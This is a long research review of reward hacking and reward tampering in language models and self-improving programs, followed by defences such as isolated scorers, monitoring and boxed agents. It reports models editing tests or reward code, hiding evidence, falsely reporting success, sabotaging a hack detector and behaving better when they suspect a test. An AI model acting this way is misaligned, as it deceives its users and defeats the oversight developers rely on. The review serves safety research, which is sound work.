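*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested how models behave when their beliefs about their scorer are changed. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that the scorer rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and later found that it could not finish its task without the tool.

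| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the scorer rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the scorer rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training on reward | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training on reward | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its honesty came to depend on its beliefs about the scorer much more than the early version's did.

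Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style. As training went on, o3 increasingly followed the scorer's preference over those of users and OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users' preferences against the leadership's instead, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to whatever it read. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. It shifted towards the scorer's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted by only 15 points, up from 2.

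These results are good evidence that training on reward can make a model care what its scorer wants, as Turner's critics had predicted. They apply to versions of o3 without safety training. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than the late version, probably because of its safety training. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values the scorer's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal.

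Caring about the scorer's verdict does not necessarily lead to tampering either. *Physics of RL* applies to an AI that considers what the scorer wants, what will update its parameters, or what number is in a certain memory location. An AI that wants to satisfy the scorer might have no interest in replacing it, but one that wants a large number in memory would have. The o3 experiments show models doing what they think the scorer prefers, which is not the interference with the reward signal that Turner's prediction is about.

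### Writing the reward code for a successor

Suppose a company asks an AI to write the program that will score its successor's code and research plans. A reviewer examines the program and decides the AI's reward for writing it.

A reward seeker asked to write the program that scores its successor writes whatever it expects the reviewer to rate highly. If the reviewer checks every line, the AI writes a program that scores correctly. If the reviewer only tries the program on ten sample answers, the AI has no reason to make it work on any others. The AI has a reason to make the program lenient only if its own reward rises with the successor's score. It might then write one that awards full marks whenever a test crashes. If the AI could reach the file that determines its own reward, it might edit that instead.

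This assumes that the AI cares only about reward for the present job. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) describes reward seekers with a wider notion of "self", which might include every model with the same parameters. If the AI also counted its successor as part of itself, it would write a lenient scorer even if it gained no reward by doing so.

A task-directed system tries to measure whether the successor's work is good and asks the developers about cases their instructions don't settle, even when a lenient scoring program would earn it more reward. But it may have learned the wrong task. If its past training rewarded it for raising other models' scores, it might take that to be its job and write the same lenient program a reward seeker would, even though it doesn't care about its own reward.

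A system protecting a goal other than reward cares about what its successor will want. If it cared most about animal welfare, for example, it might write a scorer that grades code accurately but slightly marks down research plans involving animal experiments. If it thought the reviewer would notice this bias, it would leave it out and wait for a better opportunity.

| Situation | Reward seeker | Task-directed system | System guarding another goal |
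|---|---|---|---|
| An expert checks every line | Sound scorer | Sound scorer | Sound scorer |
| The reviewer tries ten samples | Works on the samples, unreliable elsewhere | Sound scorer | Favours its goal where nobody looks |
| Its reward rises with the successor's score | Lenient scorer | Sound scorer | Lenient if it needs the reward to avoid retraining |
| Developers offer it control of its own reward | Accepts | Carries on with the job | Declines, to avoid suspicion |

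These are idealised cases, and a real system could have a mixture of motives. When the review is thorough, all three write the same program, so the developers have to vary the situation to tell them apart. They could assign the job twice, once with a reward that depends on the successor's score and once with a reward that doesn't. A reward seeker should write a stricter program when its reward doesn't depend on the score. A system that has mistaken the job for raising scores should write a lenient program both times.

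Redwood Research calls the offer in the last row an honest test. The developers truthfully offer the AI control of its training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers may then decide not to use it. But it might not believe the offer, and if developers train it to refuse, it may learn only to distrust such offers. A task-directed system or a careful schemer would also refuse.

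Developers could look for a hidden goal by comparing the marks given by many scoring programs the AI has written with those of human experts. If the AI seeks reward, the programs' errors should occur where it expected the reviewer not to look, and move when the reviewer starts checking different things. If it is guarding a hidden goal, the errors should keep favouring the same kind of answer. This comparison would fail if the AI biased only the program it expected to matter most.

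## What experiments on language models and self-improving programs show

Most experiments on reward hacking keep the reward function out of the system's reach, so they test whether the system will falsify its scorer's input or exploit a mistake in the scoring. Only a few test whether it will edit the reward code or set its own reward. The oldest cases come from programs that rewrote themselves.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

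Lenat's Eurisko rated each of its rules with a number called its worth. In accounts from the early 1980s, Lenat recalls that one of the first rules Eurisko wrote for itself quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the highest possible. The rule falsified the record of which rules had made which discoveries, so that it was credited with discoveries made by other rules. That record was an input to the rating procedure, which the rule did not change.

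Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rules could not change it. Eurisko made new rules out of old ones and relied more on those with high worth. A rule that raised its own worth therefore gained influence whatever else it did, even though no part of the program had high worth as a goal.

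*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-improving program that tests whether a rewrite is useful, rather than having to prove it as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands. The agent studies the logs of tasks it has failed and changes its own code. A scorer tests the new version, and versions that still work join an archive from which the system picks the parents of later versions. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, rose from 20% to 50%, while the language model inside the agent stayed the same.

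The agent sometimes claimed to have run tests when it hadn't, and invented the results. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. The agent's program printed special markers in its log when it used a tool, and a detector relied on those markers to spot invented tool use. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers. One version removed them from the log anyway, so the detector gave it a perfect score even though it was still inventing results.

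This was tampering with the inputs, as in Eurisko, because the detector's code stayed intact. It is a single case, and the researchers discovered it by reading the logs. Nobody had trained the language model on these scores, so the edit brought it no reward. But the system is more likely to choose high-scoring versions as parents, so without human inspection it would probably have passed the change on to later versions. A self-improving program can therefore accumulate tampering even if the model that writes its code has no goal of raising the score.

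### Models that could edit their reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports an experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks, each allowing a more serious form of cheating than the last. At first, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Finally, the researchers gave it access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward, but did not train it on this last task.

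The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of these, it also altered a file to hide the edit. A control model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, about 137 cases would be expected in that many trials.

Turner's argument that training strengthens only the actions a model tries does not rule this out. Training never rewarded the model for editing its reward, so the behavior must have generalized from the milder cheating. Further training that removed the model's sycophancy made tampering much rarer but did not end it, and training the model to be harmless made no significant difference. The experiment shows that such generalization is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it would happen in practice, because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that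 it was in training, and gave it a private scratchpad for its plans.

The behaviour can become common when training does reward the edit. *Steering RL Training* trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. The model could earn reward by solving them or by overwriting the function that evaluated its answers. It received no instructions to cheat and no training on examples of cheating. In every observed run, it learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 training steps, and in a later evaluation it did so 79% of the time.

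In the second experiment, every successful edit produced a reward, which made the next edit more likely, so the difference between 79% and one in 730 does not show that the smaller model was more inclined to tamper from the start. Qwen3-4B has about 4 billion parameters, very few by current standards, so learning to overwrite a scorer did not require an especially capable model.

Africa and Ting removed the scoring program altogether and let the model write down its own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under one of three arrangements:

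- An outside measure of quality set the reward, and the model gave itself no grade.
- The model graded its own answer, but the outside measure still set the reward.
- The model graded its own answer, and this grade was the reward.

In the third arrangement, Llama's average reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, but the summaries' measured quality stayed near 0.05. With outside scoring, quality reached about 0.20. Mistral exaggerated its grades but still answered 75% of the arithmetic problems correctly, so a model can learn to do a task and inflate its score at the same time.

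The second and third arrangements differ only in whether the grade affects the reward, so differences in their results can be attributed to that. For summaries, the grade exceeded true quality by about 0.92 when it set the reward and by about 0.55 when it had no effect on the reward. For the two tasks with clear right answers, the gap was close to zero or negative when the grade had no effect. Decoupling the grade from the reward therefore removed the incentive to exaggerate but left much of the exaggeration in summaries. This is expected, because training did not reward accurate grades either. To get accurate grades, developers would have to check them against something the model does not control.

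Africa and Ting also prove that an agent loses by being honest even once in such a setting. Suppose that one action always yields the maximum reward of 1 and that honest work yields at most r on average. Choosing honest work for a single step then costs at least

1 − r

however much or little the agent cares about the future. With the chess agent's 0.6, the cost is at least 0.4. The proof assumes that tampering is always available, free and certain to work. All of this is true for a model that writes its own grade, but rarely for one that has to find and edit a protected file.

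### When the score rises and the work gets worse

An agent may cheat because it had no honest way to do the task, or because it did not find a better honest strategy. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) rules out both explanations. Each task has an honest solution, which the researcher has carried out with the agent's own tools, and a forbidden one that provably earns more than any honest strategy. The instructions state the rules, but the software does not prevent the agent from breaking them.

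Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, another small model, on a family of tasks in which the agent repairs software and publishes a report as evidence that the current version works. The agent cannot change the scoring rules, but its score depends on the report, and its tools may let it submit an old one. The model's reported score rose almost to the maximum while its actual progress on repairs declined. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it tampered with what the scorer received rather than with the scorer itself.

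Shen found a different kind of violation in tasks that gave the agent a limited allowance for calling an outside computing service. Training led the agent to exceed the allowance and finish more jobs. The score correctly measured the extra work, so this was not reward tampering. A more accurate measure of the work would not have helped, because the reward did not cover the rule the agent was breaking.

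In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded breaking the rules, yet after 128 updates the model committed profitable violations in 97.9% of its attempts at a task involving the outside service. It also broke the rules in some tasks where Shen had seen no violations before training.

The remedy Shen tested was a fixed penalty for breaking any rule. It makes honest work the best strategy only when

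penalty > best forbidden reward − best honest reward

If an agent gets a reward of 0.9 for cheating and 0.6 for honest work, a penalty of 0.2 still leaves cheating ahead at 0.7. A penalty of 0.5 reduces the reward for cheating to 0.4, so the agent does better by being honest. Shen used a penalty of 1. In 32 new tasks where the rules about evidence changed during the work, the penalised model finished safely 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a model trained only on the task reward. Both models completed all the real work.

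The penalty worked where the software kept a complete record of violations that the agent could not alter. Without such a record, an agent can learn to avoid detection, as the one in REALab did. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds the same weakness in attempts to monitor language models. Penalising behaviour associated with hacking reduces hacking but does not eliminate it. If developers train a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning, the model may learn to keep hacking and leave the evidence out of its reasoning.

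### From passing tests to sabotaging the tests' authors

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studies a model trained on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own products, and describes three tricks the model could use.

- It could end the program early with a signal that normally means success, so that the tests never ran. This falsified the scorer's input.
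- It could return an object programmed to count as equal to anything. The tests ran as written, but could not tell this object from a correct answer.
- It could add a configuration file that made the testing software report every failure as a pass. This was tampering with the scoring software itself.

The researchers gave the model information about such tricks, then trained it on tasks where they worked. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developers' values. When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in about 12% of attempts.

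This last result matters most for self-improvement, because an AI that helps develop its successor may have to write the software that checks the successor for cheating. Sabotaging that software brings the AI no reward on the current task, but makes it easier for later models to cheat undetected. The sabotage therefore went beyond a narrow habit of passing tests, but it does not show that the model wanted reward. The model could also have done it because it resented being monitored or was imitating villainous AIs in fiction.

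Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in more complex tasks. A more successful remedy was "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still hacked, but it developed far less of the other bad behaviour. Strict instructions against hacking increased that behaviour if the model hacked anyway. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to defy its developers when it hacks against orders, but learns only to follow odd instructions when it hacks with permission. Rogero notes that researchers do not understand well why the technique works and that later work has found gaps in it.

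Inoculation would therefore not protect the reward function of a self-improving system. It limits what else a model learns from cheating, but the false scores still determine which behavior training strengthens. Other researchers are trying to discourage the cheating itself. *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) describes one promising technique that changes how developers train models.

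The researchers made the conditions unfavourable by supplying the tricks and choosing tasks where those tricks would work. But the training tasks were real, and the model had no instructions to sabotage anything.

### What finished models do with a faulty test

While the training experiments show what models can learn from reward, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models that were already trained. Each model had to write 20 short programs and check each one with five tests, one of which contradicted the program's written specification. One program, for instance, had to ignore case and punctuation when it looked for palindromes, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions told the model to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said that the developers would accept the work when all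 the tests passed.

A model could therefore cheat by editing the test file, which changes the scorer, or by writing code that satisfied the faulty test, which exploits a mistake in the scorer. An honest model could leave the test failing and report the contradiction.

| Model | Cheated in 120 attempts | Edited the test file | Fitted the code to the faulty test | Cheating attempts with a clear explanation to the user |
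|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 69 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 65 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Only 27 of the 467 cheating attempts, about 6%, involved tampering with the scorer. The models had an easier way to cheat that broke no explicit rule about files, so the low rate doesn't show that they would avoid tampering. Locking the test file would have stopped very little of the cheating.

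In 97% of the cheating attempts, two AI judges agreed that the model's reasoning had recognised the contradiction, and in 35% that it had considered whether anyone would notice. GPT-5.6 wrote of one trick, "I wonder if the grader would catch it". Qwen described an edit to the forbidden test file as a bug fix. Kimi broke the specification about as often as Qwen, but in all 83 of its cheating attempts it told the user at least something about the special treatment.

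The models' stated principles did not predict whether they would cheat. In an earlier part of the study, Ozer and Nti gave each model 200 hypothetical dilemmas about taking shortcuts at work. GPT-5.6 and both Claude models chose the honest option every time. GPT-5.6 then cheated on 86% of the programming tasks, while the Claude models did not cheat on any.

Half of the attempts included a warning that a human auditor would review every file change. With the warning, Kimi's rate of cheating fell from 95% to 43% and GPT-5.6's from 97% to 75%, but DeepSeek's and Qwen's rates changed little, even though detection came up far more often in both models' reasoning. In one case, Qwen edited the test file after writing in its reasoning that an auditor would understand why. Ozer and Nti had not planned these model-by-model comparisons, and in their planned analysis the warning's overall effect was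 too uncertain to count as a finding.

### Instructions that end cheating and instructions that do not

In 280 further attempts, Ozer and Nti instructed the seven models to follow the specification when a test contradicted it, leave the test failing and explain why. They added that such a report was an acceptable result. No model cheated, and in 279 of the attempts the models reported the problem. In comparable attempts without the instruction, the five models that had cheated did so 88% of the time.

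The researchers added this test after seeing the main results. Each model made only 40 attempts, so a model that cheats as much as 7% of the time could have shown no cheating. The instruction also settled which rule came first and gave the model an honest way to complete the job, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

General appeals to behave well have had much weaker effects. Rogero reproduces results from METR's 2025 tests, in which a model hacked 80% of the time with the original instructions. The rate stayed at 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and rose to 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods the designer probably intended. It fell to 70% when METR told the model not to reward hack, or told it that its work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease.

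*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent proves its success by finding a secret piece of text. Agents cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the text from the testing system's files, which gave them answers without altering the scorer. Without instructions against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but honestly solved only 26.1%, and all but one of them cheated.

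Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system, which produced the models' scores. A developer who measured only the overall rate would have missed this shift.

The difference from Ozer and Nti's result probably arises because the new instruction in the programming tasks made an honest report count as success, while in the cybersecurity tasks an agent that couldn't find a legitimate solution still had to fail. Instructions may therefore work best when cheating comes from a conflict between two instructions, and less well when cheating is the only way to get a high score. A model that edits its own training code will often be in the second situation, because nobody can promise it a high score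 for an improvement it failed to make.

Users may also be unable to find out afterwards what a model has done. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce also found high rates of false claims of success and of attempts to weaken monitoring or review in records of people's real work with coding agents. It judged nearly 2% of the sessions to contain a severe case.

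### The newest models

The latest results are better, at least for some developers. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan released tests that include a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time.

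InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a cheating rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Very capable models can therefore have low rates, though recent models do not always have them.

The figures cover much more than reward tampering. Besides tampering with the scorer, Gray Swan counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. A rate of 0.8% across all these behaviors does not measure how often a model would alter its reward code if it could.

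Results also vary widely from test to test. Opus 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's programming tasks and cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios. It cheated about 30% of the time on a benchmark under development at Goodhart Labs, according to *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). These tests differ in how tempting the shortcut is, how hard the honest work is and what counts as cheating, so no single test measures a model's general tendency to cheat.

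peralice also found a reason to doubt that low rates would carry over to real work. In one environment designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. After peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, with a fall from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 sometimes works out for itself that it is in a test, its score will look better than its behaviour elsewhere.

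The finding comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line might have worked as an ordinary hint about what people wanted, much as Ozer and Nti's instruction did. Fable 5.2 still cheated less than its predecessor without the line, so the improvement may be real but smaller than the benchmark suggests.

Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Of the three that Rogero compares, two found that they generally do, and the third found the reverse. The exceptions in the first two were OpenAI's GPT models in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter at least as much as capability. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in METR's software tasks than any other public model METR had tested that way. Five months later, OpenAI released the model with the lowest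 cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

### What the behaviour says about motive

UK AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the task should not permit, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. A count of such cases therefore does not show whether a model was seeking reward, had misunderstood its instructions or had fallen back on a habit.

*Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's decision to exploit a task depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. A fixed habit of making tests pass should not vary with such beliefs, so habit alone does not explain the result. The model appears to consider the scorer when deciding what to do, as o3 did in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

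A model could take the scorer into account for several reasons. Kimi's behaviour is consistent with believing that passing the tests is the real job, since it told users what it had done and asked them to correct the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash is more likely to have wanted the pass itself. In a search task, it wrote a correct program, added a line that returned the expected answer for the one faulty test, and reported success without mentioning the contradiction. But it might have left that out because it had learned that users dislike complications in a report.

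The instruction that ended cheating also can't show whether a model is trying to do what the user intends or aiming for a high score. A model trying to do what the user intends would follow the instruction because it makes that intention clear. A model aiming for a high score would follow it too, because it implies that an honest report will score well. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to make the user's wishes clear while letting the model score higher by ignoring them. Shen's tasks do this during training, and the small model learned to choose the higher score. This still shows only which behavior the training strengthened, and the model may have had no concept of reward.

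The evidence that these systems act for the sake of future reward (premise 3) is weaker than the evidence that they tamper. Eurisko and Qwen3-4B both interfered with their scoring, though Eurisko certainly had no desire for reward and Qwen3-4B did not need one. So even if a developer could prove that a model does not seek reward, the model might still tamper with its scores. The motive matters a great deal, though, for forecasting what a far more capable system would do. A model that repeats a habit that worked in past training may tamper only with the test file, while a system that wants reward has reason to look for new ways to get it and to keep people from taking it back.

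None of these experiments gave a system the chance to secure its reward permanently, because the tasks were short and any gains ended with them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument concerns an agent that operates for years and has enough power to protect its gains. Such an agent might also wait for a better opportunity, and until then its test results would look the same as an honest model's. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment to seek a better score, but they too were trying to succeed at a particular task.

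The experiments may also exaggerate the danger in some ways. Researchers often place the reward code where a model can easily find it, describe the tricks in advance or choose tasks that encourage cheating. A careful developer would do none of these things, and a more capable system could more often earn its reward by doing the task as intended.

A low rate offers less protection in a system that improves itself than in one that answers separate requests because, as Yampolskiy argues, small risks add up over many edits. A bad answer to a separate request usually affects one user. In a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, an edit that falsely raises the score can make the agent that wrote it the parent of the next version, so a rare event may be enough to change every later version.

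## The case for sandboxing and access restrictions

If a single edit can corrupt every later version of a system, developers have good reason to prevent such an edit from affecting the score. They can do this by isolating the reward function from the agent, without first determining what the agent wants.

### What isolation changes

Isolation prevents the agent's actions from affecting the reward code. If the gridworld's designers moved the reward function's settings to a computer the agent could not reach, the agent could earn more reward only by changing the state of the grid.

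Isolation leaves the agent's goal unchanged. If the chess agent cannot type the command that installs "return 1", its best option is honest play, worth 6. But it would still value the rewrite at 10, and would type the command if somebody restored its access. Isolation is meant to make premise 5 false, but it does not affect premise 3, the claim that the agent acts for the sake of future reward.

Isolation is useful while researchers still disagree about premise 3, because a file that a system cannot write to is safe whether the system seeks reward, has learned a bad habit or, like Eurisko, contains a rule that happens to inflate its own rating. Engineers can also test a barrier directly by trying to change the file using the agent's permissions, whereas nobody has an equally simple test for a motive.

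Isolation during training may also prevent the habit from forming, because training does not strengthen tampering that leaves the recorded reward unchanged.

### The proposal in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed using a sandbox to isolate the agent from its reward signal, as part of what they called careful engineering. Their example of a flaw was a buffer overflow, a common bug in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold and overwrites the memory next to it. An agent that found one in its reward function could give itself an extremely high reward. They also suggested practical testing and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

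They did not expect to catch every bug this way, and noted that an exploitable flaw becomes more likely as the agent grows more complex and has more strategies available. They thought it might still be possible to build a small, highly reliable "core" agent that ensured that the rest behaved reasonably.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested training the reward function in advance and then freezing it, so that the agent could not influence it through feedback. However, a frozen reward function cannot be trained further to correct its errors. They presented all these ideas as preliminary and thought that fully solving the problem would be very difficult.

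### The main kinds of restriction

The most thorough restriction is to run the scorer on a separate machine, or at least in a separate environment. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training setup in which agents have administrator rights inside their sandbox and can rewrite almost any file there, including the tools that would detect changes. The developers therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox. They keep the reference answers on another server and bring in hidden tests only to mark a submission. Checking the tools from inside the sandbox would be unreliable, because the agent could also replace the program that does the checking.

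*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how much a separate scorer helps. The researchers gave agents three machine learning tasks, such as predicting credit risk, and let them edit the script that reported their results. The agents changed the script in about half of the episodes, and the changes affected the score whenever it came from that script. When the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy kept outside the workspace, the agents could still edit their own copy, but their edits didn't affect the score. The researchers counted any edit to the script, so the results don't show that the agents meant to cheat.

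In scripted attacks, when only the scorer was protected, a program could still train on the test answers in every episode. When only access to the answers was blocked, it could still alter the scorer. Only the two defences together stopped the attacks in all 240 episodes. Protecting the scorer made the agents' runs 25–31% longer, which is a substantial increase but not prohibitive.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of restrictions. They collected records of cheating on 178 test tasks and worked out which exploits each restriction would have prevented by itself.

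| Restriction, used alone | Share of exposed tasks it would have protected |
|---|---|
| Scorer in a separate environment | 82–95% for each of four kinds of weakness |
| Agent without administrator rights | About half, for leaked answers and for control of the scorer's files |
| Read-only task files | A third, for control of the scorer's files |
| No network access | 2% |

A separate environment protects against leaked answers, agents that control the scorer's files or slip extra files into its input, and scores read from a place the agent controls. The analysis covers only exploits that agents had already tried, and an agent that found one route closed might have looked for another.

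The figure for network access is low because nearly all these exploits were local. In one exception, an agent found the public source of the test, downloaded the answers and submitted them as its own work. Cutting off the network also limits what an agent can do to other people's computers, a benefit the comparison did not measure.

Developers can stop an agent from editing its tests by hiding them or making them read-only. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted their instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero but made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored their honest performance on those tasks. It worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop models from writing code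 that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

Developers can also give an agent feedback from one set of tests and base its final score on another. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), an AI research agent can have its work scored by a grader in a separate container as often as the rules allow. The agent then chooses one version for a hidden test, which the grader runs only once.

A fixed test needs to be good, because the agent will train against any mistakes in it. In *Signed RL Environments* (2026), the developers run known cheats against each grader and require every cheat to score zero, since rewarding a cheat teaches the agent to use it.

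Developers of a system that rewrites itself also have to decide which changes to allow. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can propose changes to its own prompts, tools and procedures but cannot write to the kernel, the part of the program that contains the scorers, the budget and the rules for accepting changes. The kernel rejects a change that touches its own files, makes performance noticeably worse or costs too much. A change that raises the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 waits for a person to review it. Such a large jump could be a breakthrough or the result of a flaw in the scoring.

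The system still did useful research under these restrictions. In six days, for about $180, it produced four results that improved on the published state of the art on open problems in quantum information. The experiment is weaker evidence about safe self-improvement, because the kernel rejected the system's only attempt to adopt a playbook it had written for itself. The agents also gamed lenient scorers four times, which a barrier around the scoring code cannot prevent.

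Other self-improving systems use similar restrictions. The system in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) rejects any edit to the benchmark or the code that runs it, and the system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) works in containers without network access. In *L3M* (2026), an agent can study how other agents behave and propose changes to the instructions that define their personas, but a person has to publish the changes. Human approval is the most flexible of these restrictions, because a reviewer who understands a change can object to it even if no rule forbids it.

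### When tampering stops paying

Suppose honest work is worth 6 to an agent and successful tampering is worth 10. If an attempt fails, people notice and shut the agent down, leaving it with 0. With a chance of success p, an attempt is worth

10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p

This is more than 6 only if p is above 60%, so even a barrier that failed half the time would deter this agent from tampering.

Now suppose nobody notices failures and they cost nothing. The agent can go back to honest work after a failed attempt, so the attempt is worth

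10 × p + 6 × (1 − p) = 6 + 4p

This is more than 6 if the chance of success is above zero, so the barrier that deterred the agent before no longer does.

For cases in between, let d be the share of failed attempts that people notice. An attempt is worth making if p is greater than 6d/(4 + 6d). Detection matters even more if the agent can keep trying. The last column of the table assumes each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the agent continues until it succeeds or people catch it.

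| Failed attempts that people notice | Chance of success needed for one attempt to pay | Chance that a persistent agent eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 100% |
| 10% | 13% | 9% |
| 50% | 43% | 2% |
| All | 60% | 1% |

Detecting failed attempts therefore matters as much as the barrier itself. Even a monitor that catches only one in ten makes a large difference against an agent that has to try many times.

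If people detect a failed attempt at tampering but only repair the weakness and let the agent continue as before, the agent has lost nothing by trying. No penalty will deter a system that tampers out of habit without weighing the consequences, but developers who catch it still learn which barrier needs work.

Good detection depends on records that the agent cannot alter. *Avalon-M1* logs every command outside the sandbox. *sudo L7* (2026) flags signs of tampering, such as a modified grader or a reward file that exists before grading starts. When Zheng and colleagues replayed 60 cheating attempts with evidence from the surrounding infrastructure, their system identified 50 as violations and certified none as clean. Across honest and dishonest runs, it was right in 96% of the cases where it reached a verdict. A language model that saw only the agent's transcript and the result was right 36%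 of the time.

Monitoring is harder when the work is complex. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, language models caught 86–89% of cheating on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software projects. If people noticed failed tampering 42–65% of the time, the agent in the example would need only a 39–49% chance of success.

Developers can also make an agent less confident that an opening is real. Amodei and colleagues suggested trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that raise an alarm and stop the agent if it exploits them. Suppose every genuine opening in the example leads to success, but the agent cannot tell which openings are traps. If more than 40% of the openings are traps, its chance of success falls below 60% and it no longer expects to gain from tampering. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the traps and avoid them while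 still causing harm in less obvious ways.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside the box

An agent under these measures still has a reason to break out if it thinks it can succeed. To remove that reason, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design that combines a physical barrier with a short planning horizon.

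BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts only by printing text on a screen, and the operator types back replies and rewards. It chooses actions to maximize reward only within the current episode. The operator can press a button to leave, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of zero.

The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then, the agent has received all the reward it optimizes for, so gaining power outside would not increase that reward.

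Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step. After four steps, the agent sees a way to make the operator leave and set up a machine that will give it a reward of 1 at every later step, forever. The chess agent, with γ = 0.9, would value those rewards at 10. BoMAI would value them at zero because they come after the episode. The plan would also lose BoMAI the 3.6 it could still earn in the room, so it would be a mistake by BoMAI's own standard even if it were certain to work.

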